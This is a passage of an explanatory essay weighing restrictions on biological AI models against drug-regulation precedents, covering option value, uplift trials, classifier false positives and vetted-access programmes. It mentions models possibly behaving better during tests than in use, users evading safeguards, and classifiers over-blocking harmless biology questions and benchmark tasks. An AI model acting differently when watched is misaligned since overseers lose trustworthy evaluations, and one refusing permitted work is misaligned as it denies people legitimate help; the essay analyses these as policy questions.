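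*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to biological research and gives examples of mistakes in both directions. American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, which is a clear example of an attention hazard. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on bird flu, although one of the researchers had already presented his work at a conference. The dispute drew attention around the world, and journals published both papers the next year.

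In 2013, researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence to keep the toxin from attackers, but this also limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Until then, doctors might have believed they had no treatment for a patient they could have saved. Secrecy went wrong in this case, but scientists were able to correct the mistake simply by sharing the bacterium.

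Lewis and colleagues would therefore ask who might misuse the information and what those people could find out for themselves, rather than simply choose between openness and secrecy. A government weapons programme probably knows, or can rediscover, anything that is easy to discover, so hiding it mostly hinders defenders. Unskilled attackers, however, might never get past an easy first step unless somebody shows them how, so publishing even fairly obvious information can be risky when there are many of them. With chatbots, people worry most about these unskilled attackers.

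The danger of released information also changes over time. A fact may be harmless until other people publish the missing knowledge an attacker needs to use it, or until a difficult technique becomes easier. A researcher who publishes a sequence this year cannot withdraw it if it becomes dangerous later, whereas a company that hosts a model can change what the model shares as technology changes.

### What waiting is worth

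Economists studying land use developed the idea of option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, analysed irreversible projects whose future benefits are uncertain. For example, a landowner who clears an old forest cannot get it back. If she waits a year, she can still clear it, and by then she may know whether it contains anything valuable, such as a plant with medical uses.

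Suppose that releasing a biological AI model brings 10 units of benefit in each of two periods. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it does 150 units of harm in the second period. Everyone finds out at the start of the second period whether the model is dangerous.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5 | 5 |
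| Wait, then publish if the model is safe | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Host now, switch off if it proves dangerous | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |

If waiting is possible, it is better than publishing now, because waiting is worth 9 and publishing now is worth 5. Someone who compares publishing now only with never publishing, which is worth 0, will miss this and publish. A hosted release is worth 19, more than twice as much as waiting. If the developer can switch the hosted model off in time, waiting has no advantage over a hosted release and loses the first period's benefit.

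The option value of waiting here is 9. Someone who waited but got no news could publish in the second period for an expected loss of 5 or never publish, so the best available result would be 0. The news raises it to 9. The net advantage of waiting over publishing now is only 4, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct an economist who had confused these two quantities. In this kind of model, the net advantage of waiting can be negative, but option value cannot.

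A large enough early benefit makes it negative. If the first period's benefit is 15 instead of 10, publishing now is worth 15 + 10 − 15 = 10, which beats 9 for waiting. More generally, publishing now is better than waiting if

first period's benefit > 0.1 × (150 − 10) = 14

The right-hand side is the expected loss that waiting avoids. If the model is dangerous, someone who waited avoids 150 units of harm but gives up 10 units of benefit. So even permanent release can be the right choice. Arrow and Fisher accepted this from the start. In their account, irreversibility reduces an action's benefits, which the decision maker then weighs against its costs as usual.

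Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to delay publishing weights or sensitive data when the early benefits are modest, but a much weaker reason to delay a hosted model.

The figure for the hosted model depends on the company switching it off before it does any harm, but as with Vioxx, some harm may come first. Each 10 units of harm that a dangerous model does before the shutdown lower the expected value of hosting by 1, because there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous. Hosting now is still better than waiting unless more than 100 of the 150 units of harm come before the shutdown. A company has more time to shut down a model that causes many small harms, such as by helping with fraud, than one that could do nearly all of its harm through a single answer to the wrong person.

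The answer also depends heavily on the guess about the worst case. If the possible harm were 1,500 instead of 150, the first period's benefit would have to exceed 149, rather than 14, to justify publishing now.

Some evidence suggests that option value may make only a modest difference in practice. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica. Option value justified preserving more forest, but it mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The chapter also cites work suggesting that Europe gained some option value by postponing genetically modified crops. For biological AI, too, the estimates of benefit and harm probably matter more than the adjustment for irreversibility.

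### Deaths during the wait

Deaths from delay are also irreversible, since a patient who dies in the first period gains nothing when the model comes out in the second. The calculation already includes these deaths. If each unit stands for 1,000 lives, 10,000 people die in the first period because of waiting. Publishing now still saves only 5,000 lives on average once the possible disaster is counted, while waiting saves 9,000.

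Deaths from delay and deaths from misuse are equally permanent, but a decision to wait can be changed later, unlike a decision to publish. The 150 units of harm already include deaths from misuse, so giving those deaths extra weight because they are irreversible would count them twice. The same applies to deaths from delay.

A better version of the objection is that waiting can also destroy options. The OECD chapter discusses climate change as an example. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could not recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may also be irreversible. In biology, a natural pandemic might begin during the delay, before anyone has used the model to prepare for it. A laboratory might run out of money and lose the team that could have developed a vaccine.

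Defenders of a delay should subtract these losses from the value of waiting rather than assume that nothing else changes. Suppose that waiting in the example also brings a 5% chance of missing an opportunity worth 100 units, an expected loss of 5. The value of waiting then falls from 9 to 4, which is slightly less than the 5 gained by publishing immediately.

Restrictions can also last longer than anybody planned. In the example, permanently withholding the model is worth 0, which is worse than publishing it immediately. A "temporary" restriction that officials never review has no option value, because they never use the option to lift it. Schedule I drugs show how this can happen, since the restriction itself makes it harder to collect the evidence for lifting it. The researchers who proposed restricting new pathogen data want governments to reassess the rules regularly as AI changes, according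 to Newsmax.

### What a delay has to achieve

Waiting is useful only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) says in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the example, a developer that reaches the second period knowing no more than before faces the same 10% chance of disaster and has already lost the first period's benefit.

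Waiting may not be worthwhile if tests during the delay are imperfect. Suppose they would catch half of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 7 = 2, where 7 is the expected loss from the dangerous models that pass, while publishing immediately is worth 5. Waiting is the better choice only if the tests catch more than about 71% of dangerous models.

A delay can also be worthwhile because it gives defenders a head start, even if nobody learns more about the AI model. Suppose defenders use the first period, while attackers still have no model, to stockpile treatments or close gaps in the screening of DNA orders. If these preparations would reduce the harm from 150 units to 30, waiting and then publishing is worth 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7, compared with 5 for publishing now. This benefit is different from the learning in Arrow and Fisher's model, but it supports the same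 decision. Preparing defenses also gives a government something specific to do during a delay and a way to tell when the delay should end.

Some facts can only be learned by releasing something. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. But they thought this was uncommon in environmental decisions. For example, people can study a forest's plants without cutting down the forest.

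Biological AI involves both kinds of learning. Testers can examine a model's dangerous abilities to some extent before release. Its benefits are harder to judge until working scientists use it, and users often find ways around safeguards that testers missed. Trusted access can serve as an exploratory well, providing information before a wider release. Suppose a developer gives vetted researchers access to a hosted model in the first period, which brings only 1 unit of benefit but shows whether the model is dangerous. This is worth 1 + 9 = 10, slightly more than waiting with no release. However, a trial with vetted researchers may reveal little about what malicious people would do, so the developer might still need other tests.

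Weights are hard to release gradually because any recipient can copy them for everyone else. A developer that wants to learn from users should therefore host the model before deciding whether to publish it. It must also consider whether someone else will publish an equally capable open model later anyway. If so, the developer loses the early benefit of publishing by waiting and prevents none of the harm, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

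## What a drug trial can show and what a misuse test can show

A delay for testing is worthwhile only if the tests measure the right thing. Drug trials usually do, because toxicity is a property of the molecule. A drug that damages the liver in one patient in a thousand will keep doing so after approval, and it won't become more toxic because regulators start checking for liver damage. Patients react differently to the same drug, but a large trial includes enough of them to give a fair average.

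The risk of misuse depends on much more than the model. An answer about growing a virus may be useless to someone without a laboratory, unnecessary for a virologist who already knows it, and valuable to a student who has the equipment but not the skill. The answer matters less if it is also in a textbook, or if DNA suppliers would refuse to sell what the attacker needs next. A misuse test therefore has to assume an attacker with particular skills, resources and obstacles. A real attacker can also change approach when a safeguard blocks the first attempt.

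The drug lag argument depends on tests that can measure both the harm of releasing a product and the harm of holding it back. Both are hard to measure with a misuse test.

### Conditions for an approval system

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that allow approval regulation to work for drugs, and consider whether frontier AI in general meets them. Some of the answers are different for biology. The answers also depend on whether the system is a hosted chatbot or a specialised biology model with open weights.

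| Condition | Drugs | Hosted chatbot | Open biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is identifiable | Yes, a fixed molecule | Partly, since the developer keeps changing it | No, since anyone can alter it |
| The firms are identifiable | Yes | Yes, for the leading models | The original developer, but not everyone who modifies the model |
| Tests can measure known harms | Mostly | The harms are fairly clear, their probability is not | The same |
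| The regulator can see that tests took place | Yes | Possible, if the law or a contract requires it | Difficult for modified versions |
| The regulator can detect unapproved development | Usually | Possible for very large training runs | Difficult |
| The industry and professions help with enforcement | Yes, through doctors and insurers | Partly, because there are few large firms | Hardly |

A regulator can combine results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. This is much harder with AI because a model can change after it is tested. Further training restored abilities that Evo 2's developers had tried to leave out, so a test of the original model would reveal little about the altered one. Hosted models also change. Fable 5 returned from its suspension with a new classifier, and Anthropic changed its biology safeguards again in August. A regulator could approve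 a model and its safeguards together, but would then have to decide which changes require a new application.

Carpenter and Ezell add that a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, whereas someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. Approval might therefore have to begin before training, which has no close parallel in drug regulation.

The FDA also knows where to look for harm. Researchers have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades, and a whole subfield studies the effects of cancer drugs on the heart. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can list the possible harms of frontier AI, let alone give them probabilities. Harms are easier to identify in biology than in AI generally, because experts broadly agree that the danger is someone making a known pathogen or creating a worse one. But they have no reliable way to turn a model's test score into the probability of an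 attack.

Red-teaming is a common method in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators use on financial firms. The stress tests run before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers are likewise better at finding problems they have already imagined than ones they have not. Some advanced models might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

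A drug company can't easily conceal a trial, because it needs the FDA's permission and has to involve hospitals and patients. An AI company can test a model in private and keep the results to itself. Even drug regulators have trouble getting companies to finish studies once they can no longer threaten to reject the drug. Companies made 85 commitments to run further studies of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26. Close supervision also takes a lot of work, and American agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners to do it for banks.

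Safeguards can also hinder outside testers. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) asks AI systems to predict the results of experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs with safety refusals. As a result, all thirteen set-ups can be compared on only 28 tasks, while the eleven that don't use these two models can be compared on 94. A refusal may protect the public, but it also prevents an outsider from learning what the model could have done. Developers can solve this by giving trusted testers a version without the classifiers, so governments and companies could meet this condition fairly soon.

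Restrictions on AI are harder to enforce than drug approval. Insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments, so it is hard to build a large business on an unapproved drug, but AI has no equivalent constraint. The largest training runs need so much computing power that data-centre owners could report them, but many specialised biology models need far less. A developer could also move to a country with weaker rules. A country that approves a bad drug mainly endangers its own patients. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs because AI's harms may spread across borders.

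They think the greatest obstacles are weak enforcement and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks, but they don't consider these permanent. The American drug law of 1906 gave the government no veto over ordinary drugs, and today's system took most of a century to develop. Europe once accepted weaker evidence than the United States did, but it moved towards the American standard rather than weakening it. They acknowledge that if a regulator learns gradually, a catastrophe might happen before it has learned enough.

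### What a clean record proves

Suppose that none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect. The side effect may still exist. If each patient has a chance p of getting it, the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

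Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 patients, the upper bound is 0.1%, because a higher true rate would have given the trial at least a 95% chance of finding a case. The drug could therefore harm up to 1,000 of a million later patients without contradicting the trial, but the regulator can compare that number with the expected benefit.

Genetic engineering is about fifty years old, and there is no known death from an attack with an engineered virus. Treating each year as one trial gives an upper bound of 3/50, or 6% a year, which is about one attack every 17 years on average. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without an attack. If the true rate were 1% a year, the chance of fifty years without an attack would be about 60%. If it were 0.1%, the chance would be about 95%. The record is therefore weak evidence for telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, though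 the expected number of deaths would differ tenfold.

The rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of a bad outcome. This is roughly true of patients in a drug trial but not of years, since an attacker in 1985 had no chatbot. Only the four years or so since the release of ChatGPT are direct evidence about a world with chatbots. The approximation is poor for so few years, but solving the equation exactly with n = 4 gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Nobody sensible thinks the risk is that high, but their reasons have to come from what they know about biology and attackers, because four years of data are too few to show this.

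Tests of safeguards can have much larger samples. A developer might send 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and find that its classifier blocks every one. The upper bound is again 0.1%, this time for each request, but it is less reassuring than the same figure for a drug. Somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. He may also learn from each refusal, and his requests may be very different from those the developer tested. The developer might notice and ban him first, which is a reason to monitor accounts as well as individual requests.

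### What AI added for novices

Researchers can measure uplift much as they measure a drug's effect, by giving some people the AI system and comparing them with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory.

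All participants could search the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks imitated the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy rather than a dangerous one.

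The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded in either group for this to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

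Several other results favor AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks in a single model, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, and the range includes no effect. These results are weak evidence of a modest benefit and better evidence that these models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists.

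Part of the difficulty was physical skill, which people often learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also gave participants many incorrect DNA sequences. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse, so more practised users might have benefited more. The trial was easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers supplied a working laboratory and split the process into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

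The effect was much clearer on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI increased their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose three- to fourfold.

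Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate how well the novices did. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, which suggests that many participants used them badly. Nearly 90% of participants reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards.

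One exception was a long virology task, on which the average score was 53% with AI and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that described the central method, and they think this removed most of the advantage of having AI. The result is weak evidence, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But it fits the definition of uplift, since a model adds little for someone who already has the right source.

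The two studies are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an evidence review, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also describes research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. Hong's trial is a reason not to assume that a novice could follow even accurate guidance.

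Neither study measured the outcome that matters, which is how many people succeed in making a weapon, because testing that would be unethical. Their measures are like the surrogate endpoints used in accelerated drug approval, except that no acceptable trial could later confirm them.

The results of a misuse test also don't separate harm from benefit. In a drug trial, pain relief and heart attacks are different outcomes, and a regulator can count each. A novice who learns to grow cells faster with AI might go on to study cancer, so the same improvement counts as both a harm and a benefit. Measuring the benefit would require a different trial, perhaps one that gave some working laboratories a restricted model and others an unrestricted one. Researchers could count the weeks saved and experiments completed, but most resulting cures would arrive long after the trial ended.

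### When the model has changed

Vioxx was the same molecule in 2004 as when the FDA approved it in 1999, so the earlier trials still applied. Results for AI models go out of date much faster. Hong's participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. The results appeared nearly six months after the last session, and Anthropic released Fable 5 less than four months later. A null result for an older model sets no upper limit on what a newer one can do. But it is still a reason not to treat a high score on a written biology test as proof of danger, since the older models also had high scores.

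Developers have become more worried about their newer models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable 5 could give a malicious person "significant uplift", meaning abilities they could not find elsewhere. The announcement gives no trial data for this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the following month, is more cautious. It says the company's 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for current models is no longer certain.

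Showing that a model could help an attacker is very different from being unable to rule it out. Both can justify precautions, but to different degrees, and outsiders can't tell which description is closer to the truth without the underlying data.

A company assessing its own model chooses the tests, decides what counts as dangerous and selects what to publish. If it reports a danger, the claim has some credibility because it means restricting a product that customers pay for. But the company also has an incentive to report dangers, because doing so advertises how capable the product is.

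Hong's trial is stronger evidence about the models it tested. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and published the result even though it was disappointing. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. One of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the design.

Drug companies' tests of their own products are credible because the regulator can set the standard and examine the data. AI developers could get some of the same credibility without a new law by registering their tests in advance, publishing the numbers and letting outsiders repeat the tests.

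### Why requests reveal little about intent

Even if researchers could measure a model's abilities perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which requests to block. Agreeing that a question about a virus is an attempt to make a weapon is much harder than agreeing that a patient has had a heart attack, which doctors can usually do.

Anthropic's September report describes five cases of possible biological misuse. The company chose the cases and withheld the names of the institutions, so outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim that they intended harm.

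| Research | Possible benefit | Concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make the chikungunya virus better at spreading and evading immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus, with the work planned at a military institute | The classifier blocked it, though Claude later helped edit related documents |
| A study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Recognising natural strains that could cause a pandemic | Creating such a strain, or a laboratory accident | Only weaker models helped, mostly with clerical work and planning |
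| A grant application on immune-evasion genes in the virus family that includes smallpox | Weakening a virus | Preserving or strengthening the same genes | Claude Opus 5 drafted it in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | The classifier mostly allowed it |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Medicines | New toxic agents, with the user asking for vague descriptions in progress reports | The classifier mostly allowed it |

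In each case, a well-meaning scientist could have made much the same requests. Captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. A classifier that blocked all work on venom would have blocked that research.

The user's explanation may not settle the matter either. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Those who did could have answered honestly about their intentions and still been working on a weapon.

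Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. Vague progress reports and a military institute are grounds for suspicion, but they don't prove that anyone was building a weapon. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

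This uncertainty also affects how researchers measure a classifier's mistakes. To count false positives, they need to know which blocked requests were harmless. A pupil's question about cell division clearly is, but two experts might disagree about the bird flu study, and neither could be sure of being right. The error rate would then depend partly on which expert labelled the data.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm in highly technical areas like these, and that companies should offer advanced biological help only through trusted access. Vetting users should help against an amateur posing as a scientist, but it will help less against a state programme whose researchers have real qualifications and may not know what their work is for.

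### When another model will answer

Uplift also depends on what other companies offer. In the chikungunya case, requests that Claude would have refused went to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of that part of the work but didn't stop the work.

An open model of similar ability reduces the benefit of a restriction even more, because no company can withdraw it. Suppose an unrestricted hosted model would add 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, and its developer restricts it. If nobody released a comparable model for ten years, the restriction would prevent about 6 percentage points of added risk in total. If an equally useful open model appeared after eight months, the restriction would prevent only 0.4 points.

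The length of this lag in biology is uncertain, because a lag measured on other kinds of work is only a rough guide. An open model might match the leading hosted models in programming or cyberattacks but remain behind in virology because its developers left out the relevant data. A specialised open model might also outperform every chatbot at a particular biological task.

Distillation, training one model on another's answers, can shorten the lag. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted unauthorised attempts by seven Chinese laboratories to distil Claude's abilities. In its own research, it found that the copied model could gain dangerous abilities in biology even when few of the answers were about biology, and that the original safeguards do not carry over. If that is right, a biology classifier may do little to stop a competitor from catching up. Limiting access to the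 whole model may work better, since Anthropic saw no such attempts against Mythos 5, which is not available to the public. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so independent researchers should check its findings.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to prepare. The lag is also short partly because of developers' own choices. It stays short if every company releases a model because another company soon will, but a rule covering all of them could lengthen it. One country would struggle to impose such a rule alone, which is why Carpenter and Ezell's point about international rules matters here.

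Substitutes also reduce the harm a restriction does to research. If an attacker can easily get the same help from another model, so can many legitimate researchers, and the restriction prevents little misuse but also delays little research. The decision is hardest when no other model can match the restricted one, because the restriction then prevents the most misuse and may also hold back the most research.

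## How much is blocked, for whom and for how long

Anthropic blocked almost every biology request when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If the company is right that the model's help with biology is available nowhere else, this is the restriction on biological AI most likely to work like a strict drug regulator. But two assumptions of the drug lag argument were not quite true of Fable 5: that a restriction withholds the product from everyone, and that whoever imposes it takes the blame for harm but not for delay.

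### From launch to vetted access

When the classifier detected a biology request, Fable 5 passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic expected this to frustrate people with harmless questions, but explains that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that a more precise classifier was not ready. Waiting for one would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, so the company released the model with a broad block on biology.

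Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. The new version, released on 6 August, reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, help a student with genetics, and give doctors more help with clinical questions. But according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a large fraction of requests in virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and the company advises against using Fable for professional biology.

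Biologists who wanted the full model needed access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. HLTH (2026), which organises health-industry conferences, reported on 11 June that selected biology researchers could already use it. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published on 27 August, announced the first participants in an access programme that the company was setting up with the American government. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Mythos models and to versions of Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards than the public ones. The programme was still by invitation when IntuitionLabs, which sells AI software to the drug industry, described it after Mythos 5.1 came out in September.

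| Date in 2026 | What changed | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, while a few selected biologists can use Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 6 August | A new classifier allows most everyday biology and medical questions | 58 |
| 27 August | Anthropic announces the first participants in its access programme | 79 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with the programme still by invitation | 84 |

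According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply to the programme themselves by the time the company released its next version. A biology student waited about eight weeks for Fable 5's help, including 19 days when the government's suspension made the model unavailable to everyone. A virologist without an invitation waited at least twelve weeks before she could apply, while the few colleagues who were invited hardly waited, apart from the suspension.

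Twelve weeks is very short compared with the two to nearly eight years a drug spends in trials and review, but AI models become outdated faster than drugs. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after exactly twelve weeks, so the uninvited virologist never got to use it for her research while it was the company's best public model. But if she then gets access to a better model, her project is at most about twelve weeks late, unless she also loses a grant or a colleague because of the delay. The loss is much larger for someone the programme never admits.

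### What the first classifier blocked

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small self-published probe that predates the August change, gives some idea of how broad the original block was. It used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions: the first 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5 received each question in a separate session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Opus 4.8 received the same questions for comparison and answered all of them.

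| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

In total, the classifier blocked 43 questions, or 36%. One was about natural selection among giraffes. Another was about how long muscles take to restore phosphocreatine, a short-term energy store, after hard exercise.

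The 36% is a poor measure of how much ordinary use Anthropic blocked, because half of the probe's subjects are in or near biology. At the launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 handled 95% of cases without rerouting them, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Both figures can be right, since most people ask chatbots about subjects other than biology.

The classifier blocked all 15 of the probe's school biology questions but only 11 of the 15 on virology. This is the probe's more surprising result, but the sample is too small to be sure that the classifier was harder on school biology. If it had treated the two subjects alike, a gap this large would still have appeared about one time in ten. The probe also tested only Anthropic's command-line coding tool, where a blocked question produced an error message instead of an answer from a weaker model.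 The probe's write-up calls the result a misfire, although Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology on purpose. The probe does show clearly how far this deliberate safety margin reached, since it covered harmless questions such as why giraffes are tall.

Since August the classifier has blocked far fewer questions like these, but the drop in fallbacks doesn't show how many dangerous requests it misses. Suppose users send 10,000 biology requests, ten of them dangerous, and the first classifier blocks 9,500, including all ten. An 85% cut leaves 1,425 blocks, which might include all ten dangerous requests or only five. To find out, someone has to send the classifier requests already known to be dangerous and count how many get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no rate. It did publish one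 for the cybersecurity classifier it added during the suspension.

### What a researcher gets instead

A researcher whose request triggers Fable's classifier usually gets an answer from Opus, which was one of the best models available a few months earlier. The harm is how much worse that answer is than the one Fable would have given, plus any trouble the switch causes.

According to Anthropic, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a phrase in a downloaded paper can trigger a block. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, at which point the same material may trigger the classifier again. Developers who build their own software on Fable have no fallback unless they set one up. IntuitionLabs advises laboratories to record every fallback and repeat important analyses, because otherwise a scientist may not know which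 model produced which result. Anthropic also charges users, including honest ones, for biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It says this helps to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

How much worse the substitute is depends on the task. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and it attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards lowered the overall score only slightly because they seldom applied. A scientist who had to do everything on Opus 5.5, which scored 58.7%, would see a much larger drop in performance.

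The safeguards do apply to protein design, but Anthropic turned them off when it tested Opus 5.5. Given 24 hours to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, which was better than the previous Mythos model. The public gets Opus 5.5 with the safeguards on, and in the scientific prediction test described earlier, most of its runs ended in refusals. Biologists outside the access programme may be limited more by these safeguards than by the model's lower ability. All these scores come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing both that its best model is worth applying for and that the public version is nearly as good.

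Better scores also don't lead directly to earlier medicines. According to pharmaphorum, Anthropic claimed in a blog post that Mythos 5 had made parts of drug design about ten times as fast. Suppose one of those parts normally takes six months. Mythos would shorten it to about 18 days. If the fallback model made it only three times as fast, it would take two months, so the restriction would delay the project by about six weeks. That is a small part of the 10 to 15 years between a drug's discovery and its approval. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that many aspects of speeding up drug development have more to do with policy and operational bottlenecks than with the science.

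This calculation understates the loss if the better model finds something the weaker fallback model never would. Anthropic says its system produced promising candidates, which scientists are still evaluating, for nine of 14 protein targets. If the fallback model had found candidates for only six, the loss might be three possible medicines, and more weeks with that model might never recover them. Nobody has published a comparison of the two models on blocked research requests.

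### A model for vetted organisations

OpenAI never offered GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug discovery, to the public. Business customers in the United States could apply for access from 16 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). They had to show that their research was legitimate and of clear public benefit, that they had controls against misuse, and that only approved staff would use the model, and only in a secure environment. OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the organisations it was working with.

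On 11 September OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide. Qualified laboratories in countries such as Germany and Brazil had waited 148 days longer than American ones. Wardell found that American patients often got new drugs after British patients did, but American laboratories got GPT-Rosalind first. OpenAI delayed access elsewhere because it was cautious about whom it could vet, and no regulator required the delay.

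The laboratories that had to wait may not have missed very much. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, an ordinary OpenAI model, on six of 11 research tasks, with the largest improvement in planning how to copy and assemble pieces of DNA. OpenAI also gave everyone a free add-on that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. In another test, GPT-Rosalind predicted what unpublished RNA sequences do better than 95% of human experts, when judged by its best attempt out of ten. That measure overstates how well the model would do in practice, because a scientist with a new problem doesn't know which attempt is best.

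OpenAI made a separate arrangement for people working on pandemic defence. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme in which the company pays for access by approved developers of tools such as early-warning systems. Applicants from any country can qualify, and one of the first participants was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended access to some American and allied government bodies and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that aims to speed up the development of vaccines for new epidemics. If defensive research is as valuable as its supporters believe, a restriction should delay these people least, and a company can exempt them without lifting it for everyone.

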